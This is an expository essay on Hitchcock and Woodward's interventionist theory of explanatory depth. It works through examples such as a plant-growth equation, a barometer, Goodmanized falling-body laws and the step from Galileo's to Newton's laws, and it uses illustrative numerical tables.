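# Explanatory depth as range of invariance: the account of Hitchcock and Woodward

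## Causal explanation, interventions and what-if questions

Two explanations of the same outcome can both be correct even though one gives much more understanding than the other. Newton's explanation of the tides is deep. "The salt dissolved because somebody put it in water" is true and explains something, but it is shallow. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) give both examples in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* and remark that philosophers had written a vast amount about explanation but very little about this difference in depth. They propose that an explanation is deeper when the generalization behind it would still hold under a wider range of changes to the system whose behaviour is being explained.

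The proposal rests on an account of causal explanation that James Woodward began developing in 1979. Woodward (1997) stated it briefly in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, and Woodward (2000) developed it in detail for biology, psychology, economics and the other sciences outside fundamental physics in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*. Christopher Hitchcock commented on a talk that Woodward gave in 1997, and that exchange led to two companion papers in the journal *Noûs* in 2003. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) set out the account of explanation and dispute the view that every explanation needs a law of nature. Part II adds the theory of depth. Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* appeared in the same year. *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, a review of the book, endorses its claim that the explanatory value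 of a set of equations depends on how stable they are under possible changes.

The account covers explanations that cite causes. In 2000, Woodward left open whether there are other kinds of explanation and set aside the old puzzles about single events with two sufficient causes.

### The canonical form

Hitchcock and Woodward write every explanation in one form:

> X1 = x1, ..., Xn = xn
>
> Y = g(X1, ..., Xn)
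>
> Therefore Y = y = g(x1, ..., xn)

A variable here is any property that can take more than one value, such as a mass, an electric charge, or whether or not something is a raven. Y is the explanandum variable, the quantity whose value needs explaining. X1 to Xn are the explanans variables, the quantities that do the explaining. The top line gives the actual values of X1 to Xn. The middle line is the explanatory generalization, which describes how Y depends on them. The last line gives the actual value of Y, which follows from the other two.

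Their running example is a plant whose height Y depends on the water X1 and the fertilizer X2 it receives:

> Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U

The coefficients a1 and a2 give the height gained per unit of water and of fertilizer, and U stands for unknown sources of error. A gardener can use the equation to partly explain the plant's height, though nobody would call it a law of nature.

An explanation has to meet two constraints. First, the values in it must be at least approximately true of the system in question. Second, the generalization must be invariant under testing interventions. This means that there must be some other set of values x1′, ..., xn′ for which g yields a value y′ different from y, and Y would have been y′ if an intervention had set the explanans variables to those values. The generalization can still have exceptions. Other plants may follow a different equation, and some may even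 grow to a different height with the same water and fertilizer.

### What counts as an intervention

An intervention is an idealized experimental change. Suppose that researchers want to know whether a drug cures a disease, and give it to one group of patients and not to another. The experiment is worthless if the treated patients were healthier to begin with. It is also worthless if patients recover because learning that they are in the treatment group has made them hopeful. In either case recovery may differ between the groups although the drug does nothing. Woodward turned such precautions into four conditions on a process I that changes X, where the aim is to assess a generalization according to which Y depends on X:

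- **M1.** I changes the value of X for the individual in question, and the change in X is due entirely to I.
- **M2.** According to the generalization, Y has a different value at the new value of X than at the old one.
- **M3.** I affects Y, if at all, only through X. It does not cause Y directly, it leaves alone the other causes of Y, and it leaves alone the way in which those causes act on Y. The same goes for whatever causes I.
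- **M4.** I is not correlated with other causes of Y.

M3 and M4 both exempt causes that lie on the path from I through X to Y. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the experimenters' action causes the bacterium's death, which causes recovery. This violates neither condition, because killing the bacterium is how the drug works. The placebo effect violates M3, and the healthier treatment group violates M4.

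Unlike the other conditions, M2 concerns what the generalization implies rather than how the change came about. The three-condition version of 1997 omits it. So does the later wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which also strengthens M1 by requiring the intervention to take over X completely and cut it off from its previous causes. By 2003 Hitchcock and Woodward were using the term "testing intervention" for the idea behind M2. An intervention is a change of X with the right causal history, and a testing intervention is one under which, according to the generalization, Y would take a different value.

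The standard illustration is a barometer. In some region, changes in atmospheric pressure are the only cause of both a barometer's readings and storms, and the barometer has no effect on the weather. Readings and storms are therefore correlated. An investigator who knows none of this wants to find out whether the readings cause the storms. Changing the reading by changing the atmospheric pressure would not test this, because the pressure would also affect storms by a route that bypasses the barometer, contrary to M3. Woodward's investigator instead sets the dial to high or low according to a random number generator and drives a nail through it, so that atmospheric pressure no longer affects the reading. The correlation should then vanish, because storms still depend on the pressure while the dial stays fixed. The generalization linking readings to storms is therefore not invariant under interventions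 on the reading, and nobody can use it to explain a storm.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a notation for the contrast between seeing a value and setting it. For a storm S and a barometer reading B, observing a low reading changes the probability of a storm:

> P(S | B = low) ≠ P(S)

Setting the reading to low leaves that probability where it was:

> P(S | do(B = low)) = P(S)

A natural process that satisfies the conditions is also an intervention, even if no human being is involved, as in a natural experiment. An intervention also does not have to be something anyone could carry out. Nobody can move the Moon, yet the Moon's attraction explains the tides, because the claim is about what the tides would do if that attraction were different. In 1997 Woodward went further and allowed that some of the relevant interventions are physically impossible.

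### Why the counterfactuals have to be about interventions

A counterfactual is a statement about what would be the case if something else were the case. On this account, explanations work by supplying true counterfactuals, but not every true counterfactual is explanatory. The sentence "If the barometer reading were falling, a storm would be coming" is true on what Woodward calls the passive interpretation, because a falling reading would mean falling pressure, and falling pressure brings storms. It is false on the active interpretation, which says that lowering the reading by an intervention would bring on a storm. A theory that accepted passive counterfactuals as sufficient for explanation would therefore imply that barometers explain the weather.

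On the passive reading, we reason backwards from an effect to its cause, and then forwards to another effect. David Lewis, whose theory of causation also relies on counterfactuals, excluded such "backtracking" by ranking possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one, allowing small miracles to make the antecedent true. Hitchcock and Woodward want roughly the same class of counterfactuals as Lewis but do not adopt his ranking. For them, the antecedent describes a hypothetical experiment, and the conditions on interventions determine what stays fixed in it.

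An obvious objection is that this account of interventions is circular. Its conditions are stated in causal terms, so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the notion. Woodward accepts this but denies that it does harm. To decide whether a process is an intervention on X with respect to Y, one needs to know how the process changes X and how it is related to the *other* causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y, which is the question at issue. Experimental practice seems to support him, since people do discover causal relations in this way without knowing the answer beforehand. He does, however, give up on reducing causal facts to non-causal ones.

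Some metaphysicians also ask what in the world makes the counterfactuals true, and suggest powers, dispositions or laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, interventionists have mostly declined to answer in those terms. They reply that ordinary science gives all the explanation anyone needs, and that Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, explains why a bottle would fall if somebody dropped it. Even if this reply is unsatisfying as metaphysics, we can compare the depth of explanations without settling what makes counterfactuals true. We need to know which ones are true, and experiments can often establish that.

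### A gas in a rigid container

Woodward's simplest complete example is a gas in a rigid container connected to a heat source. The temperature rises and so does the pressure. Woodward explains the pressure's new value by citing the new temperature, the constant volume and the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T the absolute temperature and R a constant.

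The ideal gas law by itself does not specify which of its quantities is to be explained. In this setting, the walls determine the volume and the heat source determines the temperature, so the explanatory generalization is P = nRT/V, with P as the explanandum variable. If the container holds one mole of gas in 25 litres and the temperature rises from 300 to 400 kelvin, the formula gives a final pressure of about 133 kilopascals.

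So far the explanation has shown that the pressure was to be expected. We can use the same formula to answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, or what-if questions for short. These are questions about what Y would have been if some X had been set to another value.

| What if ... | Pressure would have been about |
|---|---|
| the gas had stayed at 300 kelvin? | 100 kPa |
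| the gas had warmed only to 350 kelvin? | 116 kPa |
| the container had held 50 litres, at 400 kelvin? | 67 kPa |
| the container had held two moles, at 400 kelvin? | 266 kPa |

These answers are correct, at least to a good approximation, so they show which quantities the pressure depends on and how it varies with them. In Woodward's view, the derivation is an explanation because it provides this information. If the gas law failed whenever someone heated the gas or changed its volume, the derivation would still give the correct pressure for the actual case but would not explain it. The law does fail under some conditions, such as when the molecules take up an appreciable share of the container, and the van der Waals equation still holds under some of those conditions.

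An explanation can be used to answer questions that go well beyond putting new numbers into a formula. Woodward opened his 1997 paper with the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. A textbook treats the wire as a row of tiny charges, applies Coulomb's law to each and adds up the contributions. The resulting field strength is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. This formula shows how the field would change with a larger charge or a greater distance. The same method also gives the field if the wire were bent into a circle, wound into a coil, or replaced by a charged sphere, in which case E = Q/(4πε₀r²) for a total charge Q. It also shows that the field would be the same whether the wire were copper or iron.

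### The threshold

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of explanation, devised a well-known example of a derivation that explains nothing. Its premises are that all men who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant, and that Mr Jones is a man who takes them regularly. It follows that Mr Jones fails to get pregnant. Both premises are true, but the pills are not the reason he fails to get pregnant.

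To put the example in canonical form, let X be whether Jones takes the pills and Y whether he gets pregnant. If he had stopped taking them, he would still not have got pregnant. Woodward points out that the general premise can be read in two ways. If it means only that men who take the pills do not get pregnant, it is true, but it does not cover men who do not take them, so there is no change for an intervention to test. If it means that pregnancy in men varies with pill-taking, it is false. On either reading, the premise does not hold under any testing intervention.

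Ms Jones, by contrast, is fertile, has intercourse regularly and takes the pills. The generalization that applies to her is that women in this condition do not get pregnant if they take the pills and do if they don't. This is crude, and it is too strong as a universal claim (Woodward himself weakens it to "will or at least may"). Even so, it identifies something that makes a difference, since Ms Jones might well get pregnant if she stopped taking the pills.

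To explain anything, a generalization must be invariant under at least one testing intervention. It is not enough for the generalization to be true, whatever follows from it. This requirement is deliberately weak. The plant equation meets it if moderate changes in water and fertilizer would alter the plant's height by about the predicted amount, even though the equation would fail for a plant heated to 1000°C.

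### Laws, accidents and degrees

Salmon aimed his example at Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, the best-known theory of explanation of the twentieth century. On this model, to explain an outcome is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature. The heated gas example meets this condition, and so does the Mr Jones example if the premise about men and pills is a law. The model by itself has no requirement about what-if questions that would exclude the Mr Jones example.

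The model has trouble with depth because of how it sorts generalizations. Every true generalization is either a law, which can explain, or an accident, which cannot. Woodward's example of an accident is that the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on a certain day in January 1999 were all dimes. Putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned it into a dime. The division is meant to be exhaustive, and being a law is not a matter of degree. Two derivations that each use a law therefore both pass the model's only test, and the model provides no further respect in which one could be better than the other. The plant equation fails even this test, because it has exceptions and so is not a law. According to the model, it explains nothing. But then a biologist who works out the physiology of plant growth cannot be said to have *deepened* an explanation, because the equation did not provide one.

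Hempel's defenders can reply that the plant equation is a law with an unstated clause, "other things being equal". Woodward answers that the dispute is partly verbal, and that the substantive part is about why the equation explains. He thinks it explains because it can be used to answer what-if questions correctly, whether or not an exceptionless law underlies it. This seems the better view, since a gardener can learn by trial what more water would do without any idea of what such a law would say. The extra clause would in any case only reclassify the equation from non-law to law, and Hempel's account would still have only those two categories.

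Defenders of the model can also measure depth by how general a law is. Hitchcock and Woodward agree that generality matters, but they think philosophers should have looked for it in other possible states of the same system instead of counting the other systems a law covers.

Hitchcock and Woodward replace the division between laws and accidents with a threshold of invariance and a continuum above it. Some laws fall below the threshold, so the continuum does not run from accidents at the bottom to laws at the top. One such law is that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. This law does not describe how one quantity changes with another, so it cannot be used to work out under what conditions a particle would have gone faster than light. Woodward accepts that citing it therefore does not explain why a given particle stayed below that speed. Many people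 will feel that it does, and this is a real weakness of the account.

The plant equation and Coulomb's law both pass the threshold and differ only in degree. Coulomb's law also fails, at distances so small that quantum effects matter, but it holds under far more changes than the plant equation does. A physiological theory of plant growth would presumably still hold for amounts of water and fertilizer at which the straight-line relation to height fails. For Hitchcock and Woodward, that is why the theory would explain the same plant's height more deeply than the equation does.

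## Invariance under interventions on the explanatory variables

At the end of Part II, Hitchcock and Woodward summarize their theory of depth by saying that one generalization can provide a deeper explanation than another if it allows us to answer a greater range of what-if questions, "or equivalently, if it is invariant under a wider range of interventions". They compare two generalizations, G and G′, that could both be used to explain the same outcome. G has X among its explanans variables and still holds when interventions set X to values within some range R.

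Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which G′ could be more invariant than G. Five concern interventions on the explanans variables. The other two concern background conditions, which are factors a generalization does not mention as variables.

### When a generalization counts as holding

Some invented numbers for the plant equation will help. Suppose that water adds 2 centimetres per litre and fertilizer half a centimetre per gram:

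> Y = 2X1 + 0.5X2 + U

Over the season the plant received 20 litres of water and 40 grams of fertilizer. The factors U stands for added another 10 centimetres, so the plant grew to 70 centimetres. The table compares the height the equation predicts with the height this plant would have reached if an intervention had changed only its water.

| Water (litres) | Height by the equation (cm) | Height the plant would have reached (cm) | Error (cm) |
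|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| 15 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 (actual) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 25 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 30 | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| 35 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| 40 | 110 | 80 | 30 |

The plant would have wilted with 5 litres, and its roots would have begun to rot with 40. The equation is nearly right between 10 and 30 litres. Hitchcock and Woodward require only that it give the change in height "approximately", and they do not say how accurate it must be.

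To compare ranges we have to settle that. The following definition is a reconstruction and does not appear in their paper. Let I be an intervention that sets X to the value x_I, and let Y_I be the value that Y would then take. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest error at which the generalization still counts as holding. The range of invariance of G at that tolerance is the set of interventions under which the error stays within it:

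> R_ε(G) = { I : |Y_I − g(x_I)| ≤ ε }

For the amounts in the table, the plant equation's range of invariance is 10 to 30 litres at a tolerance of 5 centimetres, and 10 to 35 litres at a tolerance of 10 centimetres. The range is therefore defined only relative to a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance should also be small compared with the changes in Y that the generalization describes. Suppose someone claims that each extra litre makes the plant a millimetre shorter. This gives a height of 70.5 centimetres for 15 litres and 69.5 centimetres for 25. Both are wrong by 10.5 centimetres, so at a tolerance of 12 centimetres the claim would count as holding from 15 to 25 litres, even though it gets the direction of water's effect wrong.

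### Greater accuracy within the same range

The simplest way to improve a generalization is to make its values more accurate without changing its range. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, h = (4.9 m/s²)t², where h is the height of the drop in metres and t is the time of the fall in seconds. Gravity is slightly stronger near the poles, so a constant of about 4.92 would give more accurate times there for every height.

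A grower might similarly have first estimated 2.4 centimetres per litre. Starting from the plant's actual height, this estimate gives 46 centimetres for 10 litres and 94 for 30, with errors of 3 and 5 centimetres. Correcting the coefficient to 2 reduces both errors to 1 centimetre. But at a tolerance of 5 centimetres, both equations hold for the same amounts of water in the table.

Hitchcock and Woodward put this case first on their list, but they add that it might be natural to regard accuracy as a virtue distinct from depth, which leaves open whether the corrected equation is deeper. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, observes that we do not automatically treat a more accurate generalization as deeper. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010), in *Dissecting Explanatory Power*, also list factual accuracy as a separate dimension, partly independent of the others and often in conflict with them.

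However, if we lower the tolerance to 2 centimetres, the corrected equation still holds from 10 to 30 litres, but the equation with 2.4 holds only from 15 to 25, so the difference in accuracy becomes a difference in range. More generally, if G′ is at least as accurate as G under every intervention, then the range of G′ contains the range of G at every tolerance. Conversely, if the range of G′ contains the range of G at every tolerance, then G′ is at least as accurate as G under every intervention. To show this for any given intervention, we can set the tolerance equal to G's error under it. The intervention is then in G's range, and therefore in the range of G′, so the error of G′ is no larger than G's.

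Even so, it seems better to distinguish accuracy from depth. Suppose one equation is accurate to within a millimetre between 19 and 21 litres but fails badly elsewhere, and another is accurate to within 5 centimetres from 5 to 40 litres. The first has the wider range at a tolerance of a millimetre, and the second does at 5 centimetres. Comparing their depth therefore requires a single tolerance, and once that is fixed, extra accuracy within the range adds no interventions to it. The grower who replaces 2.4 with 2 also learns of nothing new that the plant's height depends on, but only gets a more accurate number for a dependence she already knew about.

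Hitchcock and Woodward give another reason not to treat accuracy as simply a part of depth when they discuss conflicts between the items on their list. A theory that relates a plant's height to many further variables may predict its height less accurately, for ordinary amounts of water and fertilizer, than the simple equation does. They see the same conflict in economics, where the older institutional economics often described firms and markets accurately but explained little, while modern industrial organization theory explains more but ignores much of the detail of particular firms. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that this happens even in physics. Physicists fit the laws of radioactive decay directly to measurements, whereas deriving them from a fundamental equation such as Schrödinger's requires idealizations and approximations that make the result less accurate. Hitchcock and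 Woodward take no position on whether she is right about physics, but they agree that accuracy and depth can conflict.

### A range that contains the other

In the clearest case of greater depth, G′ holds under every intervention under which G holds, and under others too. The grower might replace the straight line with a curve that flattens above 30 litres and turns down after 35. If the curve fits the whole table, it holds from 5 to 40 litres, and she can use it to work out that the plant would have reached 80 centimetres, not 110, with 40 litres of water.

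Hitchcock and Woodward's own example is the step from Newton's laws to special relativity, where the interventions change a body's velocity. To see the size of the difference, consider a charged particle that enters a magnetic field at right angles. The field bends its path into a circle, and an experimenter can intervene on the particle's speed and measure the radius r. The Newtonian and the relativistic formulas are:

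> r = mv/(qB)
>
> r = mv/(qB√(1 − v²/c²))

Here m is the particle's mass, q its charge, v its speed, B the strength of the field and c the speed of light. The Newtonian radius is too small by half a percent at a tenth of the speed of light, by 13 percent at half the speed of light, and by 56 percent at nine tenths. If we tolerate an error of one percent, the Newtonian formula holds up to about 14 percent of the speed of light, or about 42,000 kilometres per second. The relativistic formula holds at every speed below that of light. It is also slightly more accurate at low speeds, so accuracy and range improve together here, as Hitchcock and Woodward say they frequently do.

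Suppose that the particle actually moves at a thousandth of the speed of light. The two formulas then give the same radius to within one part in a million, yet on this account the relativistic one explains that radius more deeply, which some readers will find odd. Its advantage is almost entirely that it would still give the right radius if the particle were moving far faster. Somebody who wants to know about this slow particle may not care about that. But the account has to give this result, because it measures depth by what we can learn about unrealized cases.

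We can compare two ranges of invariance without counting interventions when one range contains the other. Woodward made this point in 2000 with an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. The relation between the pressure on a car's gas pedal and the car's speed holds under moderate changes of pressure, but fails if someone stamps on the pedal hard enough to destroy it. The engineering principles behind the car's mechanism still hold in that case. Any reasonable measure of size makes a set larger than a proper part of itself, so the engineering principles have the wider range.

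### Ranges that overlap or lie apart

Often neither range contains the other. Suppose one grower has worked in dry years and has an equation that holds from 5 to 20 litres, while another has an equation that holds from 15 to 25. The plant received 20 litres. The dry-year equation gives correct answers about what would have happened with less water, but none about what would have happened with more. The other equation gives correct answers about both.

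Hitchcock and Woodward think it may be reasonable to prefer the second grower's equation, because the actual value falls "more squarely" within its range. They also allow a preference for whichever generalization is more accurate where the ranges overlap. The preferred equation covers a range of 10 litres and the other covers 15, so the preference must rest on where the range lies in relation to what actually happened, not on its width. Hitchcock and Woodward do not defend this preference, but it has some appeal, since anyone who asks why the plant reached 70 centimetres probably wants to know what would have made it taller as well as what would have made it shorter. However, it departs from the central claim, which is only about how wide the range is. It also leaves open how to decide in general which of two ranges is wider when neither contains the other.

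The advice applies only if the actual value lies in both ranges. If the ranges share no value, the actual value lies in at most one of them. A generalization whose range excludes the actual value gives the wrong height for the plant as it is, so it does not explain that height at all.

### Ranges too scattered to explain

A range can also be defective because of its shape. Hitchcock and Woodward show this with a law named after Nelson Goodman, a philosopher who invented artificial predicates that fit all the evidence so far and go wrong afterwards. Galileo's law is h = at². Its "Goodmanized" version has an extra term:

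> h + (h − h0)(h − h1) ... (h − hn) = at²

The extra term is zero whenever h equals one of the chosen heights h0 to hn, and there the two laws agree. Suppose that somebody dropped a stone from 20 metres, and let the chosen heights be 20, 10 and 30 metres. With h as a plain number of metres, and with Galileo's constant of 4.9, the Goodmanized law becomes:

> t² = [h + (h − 20)(h − 10)(h − 30)] / 4.9

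At 15 metres, for instance, the product is (−5)(5)(−15) = 375. Adding the height gives 390, and the law gives a fall of nearly nine seconds.

| Height of drop (m) | Time by Galileo's law (s) | Time by the Goodmanized law (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 8.92 |
| 19 | 1.97 | 4.91 |
| 20 (actual) | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 21 | 2.07 | none, since t² is negative |
| 25 | 2.26 | none, since t² is negative |
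| 30 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The Goodmanized law gives the right time for the actual drop. It also passes two testing interventions, since it gives the correct, different times for drops from 10 and 30 metres. It therefore satisfies the threshold as Hitchcock and Woodward first state it. We could make it pass as many tests as we like by adding more chosen heights.

Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that the law does not explain the fall at all. To get from 20 metres to a height at which the law works again, one has to skip over heights at which it fails. Any function that oscillates wildly enough will give the right value at some points. The plant equation would have the same problem if we added (X1 − 10)(X1 − 20)(X1 − 30) to it. It would still be about right for 10, 20 and 30 litres, but for 15 litres it would predict a height of more than four metres.

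To fix this, Hitchcock and Woodward require that a generalization hold under *all* testing interventions that set the variables to values in some neighbourhood of the actual ones. Galileo's law meets this requirement, but the Goodmanized law does not, because every neighbourhood of 20 metres contains heights at which it is wrong. They call a generalization that meets the requirement "stable for the actual values", although Woodward later used "stability" for invariance under changes in background conditions. They compare the requirement with David Lewis's later theory of causation, in which a cause influences its effect if "not-too-distant" alterations of the cause would have altered the effect.

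This neighbourhood condition works as it stands only if "wrong" means "not exactly right". If we allow a tolerance, the condition faces a difficulty that Hitchcock and Woodward do not discuss. The Goodmanized law has no jumps near 20 metres, and for every height within a millimetre of 20 metres it gives a time within a hundredth of a second of the true one. At that tolerance the law holds throughout a neighbourhood of the actual value, so the condition fails to exclude it.

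In that neighbourhood, the Goodmanized law is wrong about how the fall time changes with height. Raising the stone by a millimetre lengthens the fall by about 0.00005 seconds, but the law implies that it shortens the fall by about 0.005 seconds, which is a hundred times as much and in the wrong direction. The condition therefore needs the restriction that the plant example suggested. Within the neighbourhood, the error must be small compared with the change in Y that the intervention causes. Galileo's law and the plant equation satisfy this restriction, but the Goodmanized law fails it at every height close to 20 metres except 20 metres itself.

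With this repair, the condition works as Hitchcock and Woodward intend, at least for quantities that vary continuously, such as height and water. The repaired condition does not obviously apply to a variable with two values, such as whether Ms Jones takes birth control pills. Such a variable has only one alternative value and none close to the actual one, so we are left with the original threshold.

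### How the variable is set

In practice it often matters *how* an intervention gives X its new value, although it has not mattered so far. Hitchcock and Woodward distinguish two kinds of case and illustrate both with watering.

In one example, somebody waters the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it, and the plant ends up shorter than the equation implies. But the hose affects the plant's height other than through the amount of water, which violates condition M3, so using it is not an intervention. In the other example, somebody pours a large quantity of water on the plant on the last day of the season. This does no damage and seems to be an intervention on X1, the total amount of water, but the plant has no time left to grow.

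Suppose that the season lasts 20 weeks and that the plant received a litre each week. An intervention adds 10 litres, for a total of 30. The equation gives a height of 90 centimetres regardless of when the extra water is added. That is about right if the plant gets an extra half litre each week, but if it gets all 10 litres on the last day, it stays at 70 centimetres.

Hitchcock and Woodward's diagnosis is that the total amount of water is a genuine cause of the plant's height but too "coarse-grained" a variable. They suggest replacing it with a series of variables for the water received in each week, W1 to W20:

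> Y = b1W1 + b2W2 + ... + b20W20 + 0.5X2 + U

Let a litre be worth 3.2 centimetres in each of the first ten weeks, 1 centimetre in each of the next eight, and nothing in the last two. The two equations then give these heights for a plant that receives 30 litres:

| When the extra 10 litres arrive | Height by total water (cm) | Height by weekly water (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| evenly over the 20 weeks | 90 | 90 |
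| evenly over the first ten weeks | 90 | 102 |
| on the last day | 90 | 70 |

The weekly equation also shows why the original one worked as well as it did. If every week receives the same share of the total, each W is X1/20, and the water terms add up to X1 times the average of the twenty coefficients. That average is (10 × 3.2 + 8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/20 = 2, the coefficient in the original equation. Two centimetres per litre is therefore correct for evenly spread water but need not be correct for other schedules.

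The range of the weekly equation contains that of the original one and extends beyond it, so this improvement is another instance of containment. But the weekly equation is a weighted sum, so it cannot represent the harm done by several dry weeks in a row, which Hitchcock and Woodward also want a better generalization to reflect. It also does not distinguish a steady drip from a weekly soaking. Ideally, they write, a generalization would not be sensitive at all to how its variables get their values.

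They add that the boundary between the hose and the last-day soaking is fuzzy and that little depends on it. In either case, the equation gives the wrong height after some ways of delivering water. That is true for practical purposes, but the boundary matters to the definition of range. If the hose is not an intervention, it cannot be in the range at all, whereas the soaking is an intervention and is excluded because the equation fails under it. The soaking also shows why the members of the range have to be interventions and not simply values of X. Supplying 30 litres is inside the range of the original equation if the water arrives evenly and outside it if the water arrives on the last day.

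### Whether the two formulations are equivalent

In their central claim, Hitchcock and Woodward equate the range of what-if questions we can use a generalization to answer with the range of interventions under which it is invariant. As Woodward argued in 2000, we can use a generalization to answer such questions only if it is invariant under the changes they describe. Weslake finds that each kind of invariance on Hitchcock and Woodward's list is a way of answering more what-if questions.

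However, many interventions can correspond to a single question. *Invariance and Explanatory Depth*, a conference paper that criticizes the account, gives the example of a driver who moves a gear stick to third. If the relation between the position of the stick and the gear holds when she moves the stick with one movement of her hand, it also holds for infinitely many slightly different movements, each of which is a separate intervention. But the only question seems to be which gear the car would be in if the stick were in the third position.

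We could restore the match by including the manner of the intervention in the question. This is clearly right for the plant, because "What if it had received 30 litres?" has no single answer until we add a detail such as "evenly spread". For the gear stick, it needlessly multiplies questions, since they all have the same answer.

Part II itself contains an example of the opposite mismatch, in which a derivation answers a what-if question that doesn't correspond to an intervention. Physicists can derive the stability of planetary orbits from the number of dimensions of space-time, and the derivation may show what would happen if there were five. Hitchcock and Woodward find it implausible to regard this as a claim about an intervention on the number of dimensions. They say the same of mathematical proofs that show how a theorem would change if we replaced the original object with a different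 one. They suggest that such derivations may be non-causal explanations, whereas their paper is about causal ones.

That restriction does not remove every case. According to Kepler's second law, a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, examines Newton's geometrical derivation of this law. The derivation requires that the force on the planet point towards the Sun and that the planet's momentum change in the direction of the force, but the amount of the change does not matter. The areas would therefore still be equal if a given force produced more or less acceleration than Newton's second law allows. This what-if question is about something physical, but it concerns a law of motion, and no intervention on a planet's position, speed or mass corresponds to it. Imbert uses the case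 to argue more broadly that range of invariance is the wrong measure of depth.

A third mismatch concerns precision. The vague claim that this plant would have been taller with more water and shorter with less is true of every amount in the table, from 5 litres to 40, while the original plant equation holds only from 10 to 30. The vague claim therefore ranks higher by range of interventions, but a grower could not use it to work out whether 25 litres would have produced a plant of 71 centimetres or of 90. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski treat precision as a separate dimension of explanatory power, and here it conflicts with range.

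Hitchcock and Woodward can reply that the vague claim has a different explanandum variable, namely whether the plant is taller or shorter than 70 centimetres, and that they are comparing explanations of the same outcome. The reply is fair, but it means that the equivalence holds only under conditions that the central claim does not mention. The two generalizations must have the same explanandum variable, we must judge them at the same tolerance, and the questions must be about interventions and as specific as those interventions.

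Where these conditions fail, the formulation in terms of questions seems the better guide. Hitchcock and Woodward take the purpose of explanation to be answering what-if questions, and invariance matters because the answers would otherwise be false. Saatsi, who thinks the account can arguably be extended to non-causal explanations, uses this formulation in *Explanatory Power* (2022). He holds that, other things being equal, an explanation is more powerful if it gives approximately true answers to a broader range of what-if questions about the explanans variable. In causal cases, the formulation in terms of interventions still has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can carry out some of the interventions and measure the errors.

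## Invariance under changes in background conditions

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, describes a spring that obeys Hooke's law, F = −kX, where X is how far the spring is stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant for springs of that sort. Stretching the spring too far is an intervention on X, one of the law's own variables, and makes the law fail. Heating the spring to an extreme temperature can also make the law fail, even if X stays within its usual limits. Temperature is a background condition because it doesn't appear in the equation.

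The last two items on Hitchcock and Woodward's list concern background conditions. One generalization may be less sensitive to these conditions than another, or it may include as a variable a condition that the other leaves in the background. They argue that the two are equivalent, because a generalization that is less sensitive is so because of the variables it contains.

### The price of tea in China

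If the price of tea in China had doubled while the plant was growing, the plant equation would still have held. So would the correlation between barometer readings and storms, which explains nothing. Any true generalization survives countless changes like this, because most events make no difference to any given system. Woodward and Hitchcock therefore concluded in Part I that invariance under changes in background conditions does not by itself give a generalization any explanatory power.

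Yet this kind of invariance does seem to make an explanation better. If one grower's equation fails whenever the weather is cloudy for a week, and another's holds in both sun and cloud, the second looks like the better explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward admit a tension here, though not an outright contradiction.

Hitchcock and Woodward ask why a generalization is sensitive to a change in background conditions. If a grower's equation for plant height fails in cloudy weather, then height must depend on light, which the equation omits. A better equation would include light as a variable, and we could use it to work out how tall the plant would have grown with more or less light. On their view, the improvement comes from the added variable. The plant's height does not depend on the price of tea, so there is no such variable to add, and an equation deserves no credit for continuing to hold when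 that price changes.

### Galileo's law and Newton's

Their main example is again a falling body. Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², contains only the height of the drop and the time it takes. It fails on Mars, and it also fails for a drop from a height that is large compared with the Earth's radius. Newton's second law and his law of gravitation together yield a generalization that holds in both cases. For a body that starts from rest at a height h above a planet of mass M and radius R, and falls without air resistance, it is:

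> t = √(r³/(2GM)) × [arccos √(R/r) + √((R/r)(1 − R/r))], where r = R + h

G is the gravitational constant, and the arccosine is in radians. We derive the formula by using conservation of energy to find the body's speed at each distance from the planet's centre, then adding up the time it spends on each stretch of the fall. When h is small compared with R, the formula reduces to h = ½(GM/R²)t². For the Earth, GM/R² is about 9.8 metres per second squared, which gives Galileo's constant of 4.9. A different mass or radius would have given a different constant.

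| Drop | Time by Galileo's law (s) | Time by Newton's laws (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m on Earth | 4.52 | 4.51 |
| 100 m on Mars | 4.52 | 7.32 |
| 100 m on a planet with the Earth's radius and twice its mass | 4.52 | 3.19 |
| 6,371 km (one Earth radius) on Earth | 1,140 | 2,070 |

Hitchcock and Woodward mention the drop on Mars and the very high drop together, but Galileo's law fails for different reasons in the two cases. The planet's mass and radius are background conditions for the law, so the drop on Mars shows that the law is sensitive to changes in them. But height is one of the law's own variables, and the very high drop lies outside the law's range of invariance, like watering the plant with 40 litres. The law is exact only if gravity is equally strong all the way down, and at one Earth radius above the surface gravity is only a quarter as strong as at the surface. Without air, Galileo's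 law would be right to within one percent for drops of up to about 75 kilometres.

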